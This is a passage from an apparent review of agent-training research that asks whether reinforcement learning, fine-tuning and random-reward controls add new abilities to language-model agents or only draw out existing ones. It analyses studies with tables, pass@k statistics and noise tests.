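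Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first had to raise its starting success rates. Twenty steps of reinforcement learning raised WebShop success to 34.4 percent, but SciWorld success stayed near zero even after extensive training. For SciWorld, they had to fine-tune the model on expert demonstrations, mixed with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the success rates of the resulting starting model and of four copies after 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The copies' rates are averages over their last four saved checkpoints. The researchers repeated each experiment with three seeds.

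| Trained on | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each model improved greatly in its own environment and got worse in all three others. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's, yet ALFWorld training lowered the SciWorld score more than training on a shop or a puzzle did. With the ALFWorld model as the active control, the measured gain from SciWorld training would be 28.2 points, although that training raised the starting model's score by only 20.2. Researchers therefore need to report the starting model's score alongside an active control, as they do with a general-only one.

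These results conflict less than they appear to with those of Engländer and colleagues. Engländer and colleagues measured gains over a control that almost always failed, so trajectories from any domain could supply missing basics. Liu and colleagues had prepared their starting model to succeed sometimes in every environment, so it had fewer basics to learn and more to forget. Their environments also differ in the commands they use, whereas Engländer and colleagues' models always worked in Terminus. The studies differ in model size and training method too, so none of these explanations is certain.

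Liu and colleagues propose that training does less damage to performance in other domains when the training environment gives more information in each observation and requires harder planning. They measure information in characters and estimate planning difficulty from the length of the starting model's runs. SciWorld and Sokoban have both long observations and long runs, and training on them did the least damage overall. WebShop has long observations but shorter runs, while ALFWorld has the shortest observations, at 1,572 characters compared with roughly 3,000 in the other three environments. Four environments are too few to establish this pattern, and the researchers call the evidence indicative.

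A simpler explanation is that a model forgets more when it specialises more. ALFWorld training produced both the largest gain on its own task and the most damage on other tasks. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a model on Sokoban for 300 steps, until its gain exceeded ALFWorld's. The Sokoban model still scored higher on WebShop than the ALFWorld model, at 36.9 percent compared with 30.5. But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7 percent, slightly below the ALFWorld model's 10.0, so specialisation may account for some of the damage.

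A more direct test added irrelevant text to the observations during training, such as a mention of the colour of a wall. The published success rates imply that this gave a combined score in other environments 6 to 33 percent higher than training without it, depending on the training environment and starting model. For one of the two starting models, the percentages printed in the paper are higher than its success rates imply. The added text mostly reduced the drop in scores caused by training. Only the WebShop-trained model exceeded its starting score, rising from 21.9 to 25.8 percent on ALFWorld.

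The ALFWorld-trained model scored 30.5 percent on WebShop with step-by-step reasoning, but 1.0 percent when the researchers disabled it. The starting model had scored 38.3 percent with reasoning. Without the starting model's score with reasoning disabled, we can't tell how much of the drop from 38.3 to 1.0 percent came from training and how much from the change in format. Either way, a model with a near-zero control score may have been fairly competent before.

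*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where training on a different domain did help. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a grid game in which the controls A, B, C and D correspond to unknown directions that change between environments. The agent solved four tasks in a row in each environment and wrote itself notes between tasks. Success on the fourth task rose from 28 to 76 percent, and scores also improved on a different game and in a simulated terminal.

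The improvement on the terminal tasks is difficult to interpret. If the model had learned to use notes from earlier tasks, it should have scored higher on later tasks in a sequence than on early ones, but it did not. The researchers suspect that the tasks in a sequence were too loosely related for notes to help, and caution that the cause of the improvement needs more investigation. Training on the same game one task at a time would show whether the notes mattered.

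### The same agent training after different preparation

One can also hold the agent training fixed and vary what came before it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, compares two checkpoints of one model, from before and after a late pretraining stage devoted to reasoning. Yandex gave both the same cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning that prepares a model to act as an agent. The later checkpoint resolved 54.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified and the earlier one 31.0 percent. On most other agent benchmarks, the gain was 1 to 8 points.

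The same agent data thus produced very different agents, depending on the model trained on it. However, according to the report's abstract, the extra stage covered both reasoning and agentic interaction, so the 23.2 points can't be credited to reasoning alone.

Yandex also tested the effect of earlier tool-use data more directly, but does not report scores. After the same cold start, a checkpoint trained on reasoning without tools did substantially worse than a Qwen model on most agent benchmarks. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is little evidence about tool-use data. Adding tool-use data during pretraining substantially narrowed the gap, which is more informative. In later reinforcement learning, a model pretrained with agentic data also trained more stably and reached a higher level than one pretrained without it. When Yandex expanded its synthetic tool-use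 tasks, covering new domains helped more than adding similar tasks in existing ones. This fits the large shares that training on other domains recovered in Engländer and colleagues' experiments.

Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, ran a better-controlled comparison with published scores. They continued pretraining three models on one of three corpora, using the same number of tokens from each: general text, agent trajectories, or "skills", which are packages of written instructions and files that explain how to do a task. They then fine-tuned each model identically on function calls, along with a copy that had skipped the extra pretraining. The scores are averages over four tool-use benchmarks and five random seeds.

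| Extra training before fine-tuning | 1.6B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.4 | 28.5 |
| General text | 18.2 | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| Agent trajectories | 20.6 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| Skills | 25.4 | 38.4 | 53.5 |

Training on general text produces 38, 26 and 19 percent of the gain from training on skills, in order of model size. Without that control, Sun and colleagues would have credited the whole gain to the skills, although some of it comes from more training of any kind. Training on trajectories produces a larger share, between 42 and 62 percent. The benchmarks mainly test choosing and calling tools, so the shares could differ for long tasks in a live environment.

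### Giving every model the same task training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, turned matched training into a method for comparing models. They tested question answering and mathematics, not agents. Among the 56 base models they studied, those trained after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing. The average lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

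The researchers suspected that newer models had already been trained on the kind of task in these tests, for example through instruction data in pretraining. They fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' leads on both tests shrank to about 0.5 points, and neither was statistically significant. The older models gained much more from this fine-tuning, often rising from chance level.

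To check the method, the researchers used only older models and deliberately created a lead by fine-tuning copies of them on the task data. The copies then led the originals by 8.6 and 22.3 points. After both groups received further task training, the leads fell to 0.6 points. Equalising training can therefore remove an advantage known to come from task practice.

Applied to agents, the method would use the same in-domain trajectories to train two models that start with different scores. If their scores converged, the original gap would probably reflect familiarity with the task or harness. If a gap remained, the models would differ in something that this amount of training does not supply. The comparisons by Yandex and by Sun and colleagues work this way, and a large gap remained in both. That doesn't prove a deeper difference in ability, because the method requires enough task data to make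 every model equally familiar with the task, and a short cold start may provide much less. Repeating the comparison with increasing amounts of data would show whether the gap was still closing.

When two models score the same after task training, earlier task training may not explain the original gap between them. The training can teach one model a skill that the other had already acquired in some other way. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recreating the original gap with task data alone, and an agent study could do the same.

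### Rewards without information

The controls so far change the data. A reinforcement learning control can instead keep the tasks and randomize the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this in mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with correct rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, or 74 percent as much. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so at least in this case most of the improvement did not require that information.

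Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that about 65 percent of the model's answers worked through the problem by writing code before training, and over 90 percent did after training with spurious rewards. This model's answers were also more often correct when they used code. Training seems to have made a useful habit more common, which would be elicitation in the sense used here.

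It is less clear how a random reward could favour any habit, since every answer is as likely to score above its group's average, and so gain probability, as below it. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, but its lower limit of 0.72 still applies. Clipping therefore limits random downward pushes on tokens that are already likely but not upward ones, which favours those tokens.

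Other researchers dispute this account. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping under random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists two further explanations. One is contamination. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The other is that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. The gains also largely vanished on a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. A random-reward result for one model therefore may not hold for another.

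The size of the gain also depends on the untuned baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should beat the same model given a standard prompt with worked examples, since such a prompt requires no training. If the baseline scores low because of a poor prompt, any later training looks more effective, whatever reward it uses.

### What random rewards reveal about the starting model

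Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested what a model is ready to learn by comparing training with correct and random rewards. They trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic problems, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain any improvement. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Once midtraining had begun, some runs also improved greatly with random rewards.

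Their most useful result for near-zero baselines comes from training with correct rewards. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5 percent before training. After the same training, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent, so their equal low scores did not reflect a large difference in how much each model could gain.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the difference comes from the answers or from the model trained on them. They recorded answers from two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, assigned random rewards to the answers, and trained both checkpoints on identical copies of this data. Each row covers 16 runs.

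| Source of answers | Model trained | Score before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The last two rows are better evidence than the second, because almost all of the second row's average gain comes from one run. That run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, which contributes 4.2 of the 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

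The best scores also need care because the best of many runs may be partly luck. Mao and colleagues define what a model can reach as the highest expected score over the permitted training procedures, which averages over luck. Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces information about correct answers, which the random reward was supposed to exclude.

A random reward removes one source of information, but the instruction in the prompt can still bring out what the model already knows. When the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as high as 68.5 percent. With random tokens alone, it never exceeded 23 percent.

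### Random-reward controls for agents

No published study seems to have applied random rewards to an agent that acts over many turns. The result would be hard to interpret if the model scored near zero. With correct rewards, GRPO usually learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a model succeeds in 0.18 percent of attempts, like the general-only control on AppWorld, only about 1.4 percent of groups of eight would include a success. Correct rewards might then produce no improvement because they would almost never differ within a group. Random rewards would differ in nearly every group, but with so few successes they would mostly reinforce failures.

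Some agent studies include training that ignores whether attempts succeeded. Liu and colleagues mixed unfiltered ALFWorld and WebShop attempts, including failures, into their demonstrations. Later training on Sokoban cut WebShop success by 11 percent in the model with this preparation, compared with 56 percent in the model without it. The researchers suggest that exposure to an environment can by itself consolidate what a model knows about it. But the prepared model had also trained on SciWorld demonstrations, which could have contributed to the smaller drop.

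Zeng and colleagues' unfiltered trajectories are a closer match for supervised fine-tuning. Their smallest model, when trained without the filter for success, kept 61 percent of its gain over the general-only control on the tasks its training covered. GPT-4 succeeded in many of the unfiltered runs, so the data were far from random. A stricter control would train only on failed trajectories, matched to the successful ones in task, length and teacher. If a model trained this way recovered most of the gain, learning the format and habits of agent work would explain the gain better than learning the solutions.

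Correct rewards can also teach an agent something other than the task. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to call a tool when the prompt contained a superficial feature that had coincided with high reward in training. The researchers detected this with prompts that contained the feature but did not need the tool. The false associations formed only for tools that the agents already used reliably, so an agent that can barely call a tool would probably pass such a test for the wrong reason.

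## Sampling the untuned model many times

A model that fails a task on its first attempt may still solve it on the fiftieth. Researchers can therefore test what fine-tuning added, without training a control model, by giving the untuned model many attempts at each task and counting the tasks it solves at least once. If the untuned model sometimes solves a task, fine-tuning only made success on that task more reliable.

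One real success shows that the untuned model can solve a task, but repeated failures only put an upper bound on its success rate. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts needs 299 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds in 0.1 percent needs almost 3,000. Making 299 attempts at each of the 57 AppWorld tasks in Engländer and colleagues' study would take about 17,000 runs.

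The number of attempts also needs an upper limit, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, and so in principle would eventually write any solution by chance. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, but reply that their untuned models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, a practical number.

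### Mathematics and code

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. They started from pretrained base models in mathematics and from previously fine-tuned models in code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of scientific problems, an untuned 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

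Lucky answers could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. The untuned model solved 25 GSM8K problems at a success rate below 5 percent, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the same was true of 5 of 6 problems after the researchers set aside one ambiguous case. The curves for code were similar, and a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Loss of variety explains only part of the decline, because the trained model still fell behind when the researchers raised its sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the untuned model's.

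By contrast, a model given supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions stayed clearly above the untuned one along the whole curve. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned new ways of reasoning from the stronger model. The case against "new" abilities concerns reinforcement learning, so it does not apply to agents trained on a stronger model's trajectories.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

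Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the correct answers an untuned model reaches only after many attempts are lucky. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the untuned one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

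With this many attempts, small errors by the judge matter a great deal. Suppose the untuned model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 100 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of flawed solutions. The judge then has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one of them. If it wrongly rejects a sound solution, a problem that the untuned model solved only once can be counted as unsolved. Wen and colleagues tried strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts and checked difficult cases by hand, which makes the AIME result credible. It still conflicts with the hand-checked cases from AIME 2024, but there were only six of those.

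### The dispute in 2026

In most of the recent measurements, reinforcement learning on final answers mainly makes models succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve. Researchers still disagree about whether and when it also lets them solve some new problems.

An average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. After standard training in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model could solve 5.4 percent of problems for the first time but could no longer solve another 6.3 percent. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked 976 test problems, with 256 attempts at each. The untuned model never solved 265 of them. After 20 passes through the training data, it solved 38 of those 265 but no longer solved 152 of the other 711. Chen and colleagues conclude that training does enable a model to solve new problems, but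 that larger losses hide this gain.

Their own test for sampling noise weakens the first half of that conclusion. If a model's success rate on a problem has not changed, its successes should fall at random across the attempts before and after training. With K attempts each time, the chance that all c successes come afterwards is

C(K, c) / C(2K, c).

For K = 256 this is 50 percent for one success and 3.1 percent for five. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 lost ones. With hundreds of problems to test, a few will pass a 5 percent threshold by chance, so only the losses are well established.

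An experiment in the same study supports expansion better. The researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight of its training attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the untuned model's on the harder benchmarks. Each failure received a reward of −1, so the updates made wrong answers less likely but never reinforced a right one. Because the model had no correct solutions to learn from, the new ones must have come from answers to which it already gave some probability, which is closer to elicitation than to teaching.

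*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the conflicting findings. Learning hard problems can raise pass@k on unfamiliar tasks, where the model forgets little, but on heavily trained subjects forgetting hides the improvement.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models the trade-off mathematically. A model chooses among fixed strategies, and training multiplies the probability of strategy j by exp(τf_j), where f_j is its average success and τ grows with training. Suppose strategy A always solves 80 percent of problems, strategy B always solves the other 20 percent, and the untuned model picks each half the time. If training raises A's share to 90 percent, pass@1 rises from 50 to 74 percent. But single-attempt success on B's problems falls from 50 to 10 percent, and pass@4 falls from 94 to 87 percent.

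Liu proves that if every strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, training must make performance worse on some problem. The further claim that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" doesn't follow for real models, because the proof assumes a fixed set of strategies and so excludes learning a new one. The condition may also fail for agents. Writing well-formed tool calls could be a strategy that works at least as well as the others on every task, in which case Liu's theorem allows training to improve performance on every task at once.

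Results on longer training also conflict. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL found that prolonged training kept expanding the set of solvable problems on some coding and unfamiliar tasks but reached a plateau on others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows this set and later expands it. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found the reverse order, with pass@1024 rising early and then levelling off while pass@1 kept climbing. The gains also peaked early in Chen and colleagues' data, with 70 newly solved problems after two passes and 38 after twenty.

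In the broadest check, Yang (2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, then subtracted the reverse cases to allow for chance. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Eight attempts is a lenient standard, since a model with a 10 percent success rate fails eight times in a row 43 percent of the time, so it is notable that so few problems met it. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5 percent held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

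Much of the apparent improvement came from answering before the token limit. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 percent of the change in score came from changes in how often a model finished in time. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the starting models' score rose from 44 to 80 percent when they were given 64,000. The trained models scored 68 percent at the original limit. For a later version of ProRL, finishing in time accounted for the whole gain on physics at the token limit used in its training. Yang did not test the coding and puzzle tasks behind ProRL's strongest claims. An untuned agent that runs out of steps could look incapable for the same reason.

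Small test sets add to the disagreement. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand ability, and its evidence includes a fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures are consistent with solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems, so the fall may reflect a single problem.

### A search agent with two budgets

Yue and colleagues suggested that many turns of interaction with an environment might produce the new abilities they had not found. Zhai and colleagues tested this with a search agent. Because an agent can be limited in both the number of attempts and the steps within each attempt, they define PASS@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction. When T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

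They define an agent's capability boundary at depth T as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if the trained agent's boundary contains at least one problem outside the untuned agent's, even if it loses others. Greater efficiency on problems that both agents can solve does not count as expansion. In practice, they treat a problem as inside the boundary if the agent solves it in any of 64 runs.

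The untuned agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a tool that returns one paragraph from a collection of ten. The researchers trained one copy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. Half were comparison questions, which need facts about two things named in the question. The other half were bridge questions, such as one about the nationality of a film's director, where the first search should supply the name needed for the second. Each agent made 64 runs on each of 100 new questions of both kinds, with up to five searches per run. The negative control was 100 mathematics problems without tools, since neither copy had trained on mathematics.

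| | Untuned | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved at least once | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Comparison questions solved at least once | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Bridge questions solved at least once | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Bridge questions solved at least once with at most one search | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| Bridge questions, single attempt (%) | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| Distinct search sequences per bridge question | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |

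On bridge questions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score for one attempt and raised it for many, with the tuned and untuned models scoring the same at about four attempts. This pattern is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics, and it is the main reason Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's abilities.

The imitation-trained agent produced only about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 runs on the same question. Many of its extra attempts therefore repeated earlier ones, which helps to explain its low score. However, the count treats any difference in wording as a new sequence, so it may overstate how many different strategies the other two agents tried.

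### How firm the agent result is

After reinforcement learning, the agent solved five bridge questions that the untuned agent had never solved, and failed to solve one that the untuned agent had. If training had no effect, each of the six would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶, or about 0.22. This is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning expanded the boundary on bridge questions. Comparison questions also split five to one. Pooling both kinds gives ten gains and two losses, with a probability of about 0.04, but the paper's main claim is about bridge questions.

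The direct comparison between the two trained agents gives stronger evidence. Of the ten bridge questions that only one of them solved, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine (p ≈ 0.02). The evidence that imitation training made the agent worse is weaker, since the imitation-trained agent solved three questions that the untuned agent missed and missed seven that it solved (p ≈ 0.34).

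Even with 64 attempts, luck can also strongly affect the results on individual questions. An agent with a 1 percent success rate misses a question in all 64 attempts about 53 percent of the time. If both agents had that rate, about a quarter of such questions would appear as gains and another quarter as losses. Chen and colleagues' noise test gives 2.9 percent for five successes at K = 64, so by that test a gained question would need at least five successes to be convincing by itself. Zhai and colleagues could apply this test to their five gained questions by publishing the success counts.

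Their uncertainty estimate suggests that many of the solved questions were rarely solved. They simulated new sets of 64 runs, using each question's observed success rate as its true rate. A question with one success loses it in 37 percent of simulations, and a question with no successes can never gain one, so the simulated boundary can shrink but not grow. For reinforcement learning, it shrank from the reported 81 questions to an average of 77.2, with a 95 percent interval of 74 to 80. A drop of that size implies that about ten of the 81 questions were solved only once, or that a larger number were solved two or three times.

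Other results in the study indicate how much the scores vary. On mathematics, where scores should not have changed, imitation gained five problems and lost none, a larger change than the four-question gain the researchers interpret as expansion. A checkpoint from 150 steps before the end of reinforcement learning solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the untuned agent. However, the trained model also led by two to four questions at every other search limit above zero, which supports a real gain because each limit used a fresh set of runs.

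It is also unclear how much chaining searches contributed to the result. The untuned agent solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions with at most one search, although Zhai and colleagues argue that a single search cannot answer such questions, however many times the agent tries. The agent could evidently answer most of them another way, such as by remembering one of the facts or guessing.

The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning used the same questions for both methods, but the training differed in kind and amount. For imitation, the researchers built one demonstration per question from a template, with the titles of the correct paragraphs as the search terms. Reinforcement learning used about 16,000 of the agent's own attempts, or 80 per question, and took 55 hours, compared with 12 minutes for imitation. The result may show only that imitating a few rigid examples is harmful.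 Fine-tuning on the untuned agent's own successful runs, in similar numbers, would be a fairer test of whether the learning method made the difference.

*KARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning took a search agent beyond what it could already do. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the untuned model's best in sixteen. Training could produce this result just by making the agent more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 5 to 50 percent, the untuned model would solve it within sixteen attempts 56 percent of the time, and the trained one within two attempts 75 percent of the time. The claim would be more convincing if the untuned model's score had stopped rising with further attempts while still below the trained agent's. The project also found solutions to previously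 unsolved prompts, but these need the same check for rare successes as the five bridge questions.

### Expansion or reweighting

Zhai and colleagues call their result capability expansion, but they attribute it to reweighting, meaning that training made some of the agent's existing strategies more common and added few new ones. They say this can enlarge the set of solvable problems only if the untuned model already uses suitable strategies occasionally. These claims conflict under their own definition. If the untuned model occasionally uses a strategy that works, it would eventually solve the problem given unlimited attempts, so the problem was already inside the boundary before training.

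The two descriptions are compatible if the boundary refers to 64 attempts. If training raised the success rate on a question from 0.5 to 5 percent, the chance that all 64 attempts fail would drop from 73 to 4 percent. In Li and Liu's terms, this would be elicitation, because success was rare but reachable before training and became common. The practical benefit could still be large, since few users will run an agent hundreds of times and pick out the one correct answer.

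Zhai and colleagues measured the untuned model's perplexity on the trained agent's successful runs. Perplexity is lower for text the model predicts better, and it was 2.07 for the searches and 3.08 for the reasoning. Training therefore seems to have changed how the agent used search results more than what it searched for. They also gave each model the search results from successful runs and asked only for the answer, but the scores, which ranged from 10 of 77 to 12 of 81, were too close to distinguish the effect of better searching from that of better reasoning.

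An untuned model may almost never produce a solution, even when every step is among its likely choices. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an analysis in which reinforcement learning changed fewer than 3 percent of token positions, and always in favour of a token already among the untuned model's top five. Changes this small can still matter. If a solution requires 30 particular choices, and the untuned model makes each one 20 percent of the time, it will produce the solution about once in 10²¹ attempts.

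The five gained bridge questions suggest that the change was in the second search. In all five, the untuned agent usually found the right intermediate name in its first search but failed to use it properly in the second. The trained agent copied the name directly. The researchers could test whether the untuned agent lacked only this step by giving it the name and letting it continue.

Repeated sampling is less informative about exploration. If an untuned agent opens a planted file in one run out of 64, it can open the file, but few people would have doubted that. People disagree about how readily it does so, and the rate before training is more useful for settling that than a single example.

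### When there is no success to reward

The untuned model's success rate also determines whether reinforcement learning can begin, since under GRPO the model normally learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The review of reward methods cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the model never generates a correct answer.

A success rate slightly above zero still gives an agent few successes to learn from. Zhai and colleagues' agent succeeded in roughly a third to a half of its 16,000 training attempts, which gave it thousands. At the success rate of Engländer and colleagues' general-only control on AppWorld, the same number of attempts would produce only about 29.

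Yang supplied the physical setup in five ways during training to help an 8-billion-parameter model with physics problems it almost never solved. This did not measurably improve results on new problems compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on a problem rose only after it had produced a correct solution to that problem. Chen and colleagues' method partly avoids this difficulty because it still penalises the attempts when they all fail, but the model learns from a penalty only what to avoid.

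Developers therefore often begin with supervised fine-tuning, because it doesn't require the model to succeed by itself. Liu, Guan and colleagues did this for SciWorld, and Wen and colleagues think such a first stage is often necessary before reinforcement learning.

A supervised first stage makes attribution harder. Suppose an untuned agent succeeds in 0.2 percent of runs, demonstrations raise this to 10 percent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 45 percent. The demonstrations directly added only about 10 points and reinforcement learning added 35, but reinforcement learning might have added none without the demonstrations.

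*OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares the last two stages of training, using 100 runs of one agent from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. General shell commands fell from 22.6 to 13.9 percent of tool calls as the agent switched to more specialised tools, and it became better at recovering from errors and checking its own work. These are effects of reinforcement learning on a model already trained on demonstrations, and they don't show whether the model would have developed the same habits without the demonstrations.

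Supervised fine-tuning can also change whether later reinforcement learning appears to expand what a model can solve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mainly improved pass@1, but reinforcement learning applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers suspect that supervised training had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less to discover. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to confirm expansion, because some of Yue and colleagues' untuned models caught up with their tuned versions only after hundreds of attempts.

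Sampling the model many times after each training stage would show more precisely what each stage contributed. Suppose the pretrained model never solves a task in several hundred attempts, the model trained on demonstrations solves it occasionally, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, usually solves it. Then the demonstrations made the model able to solve the task, and reinforcement learning made it reliable. This conclusion still depends on knowing what was in the pretraining data. Yandex included trajectories from its own reinforcement learning runs in the pretraining data for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, so a model may have learned from the results of reinforcement learning without undergoing it.

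## Testing base models that cannot yet run as agents

Repeated sampling is informative only if the model can act at all, and many pretrained base models can't operate a harness. Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, giving them only the task statement. Five solved no tasks, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained release scores 80.6 percent. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2 percent. Even that score is a poor predictor of performance after post-training, because the post-trained version of this Qwen model ranks only fourth among the six.

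Yu and colleagues write that base models typically score zero even with a very large number of attempts, but their reported scores are for single attempts. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of success on every task would have about an 8 percent chance of solving none of the 500 tasks if it tried each once. With 256 attempts per task, it would solve about 72 percent of them. To test coding ability without requiring the model to operate the harness, the NVIDIA group lets a stronger agent do most of the run and tests the base model at a single point near the end.

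### Finding the decisive step

The researchers collected successful runs by three frontier models on SWE-bench Verified and two other sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. They replay each run in a fresh copy of the repository and run the task's own tests on the code as it stood after a given change. Let C be the steps that changed code, P(T) the combined changes up to step T, and V the test result, with 1 for a pass. The decisive step is

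T* = min{T ∈ C : V(P(T)) = 1},

the earliest change after which the tests pass.

For example, an agent might fix a bug in seven steps. It (1) lists the directory, (2) reads one file, (3) reads a second file, (4) edits one, (5) runs the tests and sees them fail, (6) edits the other file, and (7) rewords a comment. Steps 4, 6 and 7 change code. The tests fail after step 4 and pass after steps 6 and 7, so step 6 is the decisive one. The base model receives the task and steps 1 to 5, and the researchers test it on step 6.

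Running the tests takes the most resources, so the researchers search by bisection, halving the range of candidate steps each time. This finds the earliest passing step only if the tests keep passing after that step. If a later edit breaks the code and another repairs it, bisection may find the repair instead. The repair also makes failing tests pass, but it may have little to do with the original problem.

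### Three probes at that step

The cheapest probe measures how much probability the base model gives to the successful action. If the action consists of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, and takes up B bytes of text, its score in bits per byte is

BPB = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(tⱼ | everything before tⱼ).

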